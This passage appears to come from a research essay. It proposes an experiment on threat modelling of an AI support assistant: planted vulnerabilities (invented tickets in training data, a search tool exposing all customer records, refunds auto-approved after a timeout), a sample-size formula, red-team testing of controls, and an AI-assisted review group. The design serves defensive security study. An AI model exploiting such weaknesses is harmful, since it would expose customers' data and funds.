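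The experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers would build a system like the support assistant, plant vulnerabilities in it, and give every reviewer an identical copy with the same documents. They would randomly assign reviewers to two groups, with two days each. One group would fill in a mapping from a published catalogue, and the other would review the system however they liked. Both would get the same instruction to look for security problems, because the code review experiment by Braz and colleagues showed how much difference that instruction alone can make.

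The researchers should plant several kinds of vulnerabilities, including some that the catalogue doesn't list. They would also add harmless features that look suspicious, to measure false alarms.

| Planted item | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| Invented tickets in the training data | A standard AI threat that the catalogue lists |
| A search tool that returns every customer's records | An access problem that a good conventional reviewer should find |
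| A refund approval that goes through after two hours without an answer | A newer threat that many catalogues lack |
| An export that dropped every refused refund | An accident with no attacker |
| A password in a script on the test machine | An ordinary flaw outside the live product |
| A list of card numbers that are all dummies | A false alarm for anyone who reports it as a leak |

Graders would count the planted vulnerabilities and false findings in each report without knowing which group it came from. The findings would first need to be in a common format, because graders could easily recognise a completed mapping. Reviewers might also find real flaws that nobody planted. The researchers could test these by attacking the system, and count each flaw they managed to exploit as a true finding.

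The experiment would need more people than most of the earlier ones had. For a comparison of average recall, the usual approximation for the number of reviewers in each group is:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² / *d*²

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of recall among reviewers, and *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting. The two constants give an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If *σ* is 20 percentage points and *d* is 15, each group needs 28 reviewers. If *d* is 10, each needs 63. Recall among the STRIDE teams that Scandariato and colleagues studied ranged from 13% to 96%, so *σ* could well be more than 20 points, which would require larger groups.

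With 28 people in each group, the reviews would take 112 working days (56 people for two days each). That is expensive for a university but modest for a large AI company or a government institute.

A second stage could test the controls. Each reviewer would recommend five controls, the researchers would install them on a fresh copy of the system, and a red team would attack every copy in the same way. This would show whether a mapping makes the system safer as well as producing a longer list. Huang and colleagues did not test this, because they scored five projects without attacking them.

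A third group of reviewers, working with an AI model, would also make sense. *Auspex* (Crossman, Plummer and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool at JP Morgan Chase that drafts a threat model in minutes, compared with weeks or months by hand. In the evaluation, security experts rated the tool's output for real banking systems, which doesn't show how many threats it missed. Planted vulnerabilities would show that. Reviewers who had a draft within minutes could also spend most of their two days checking it.
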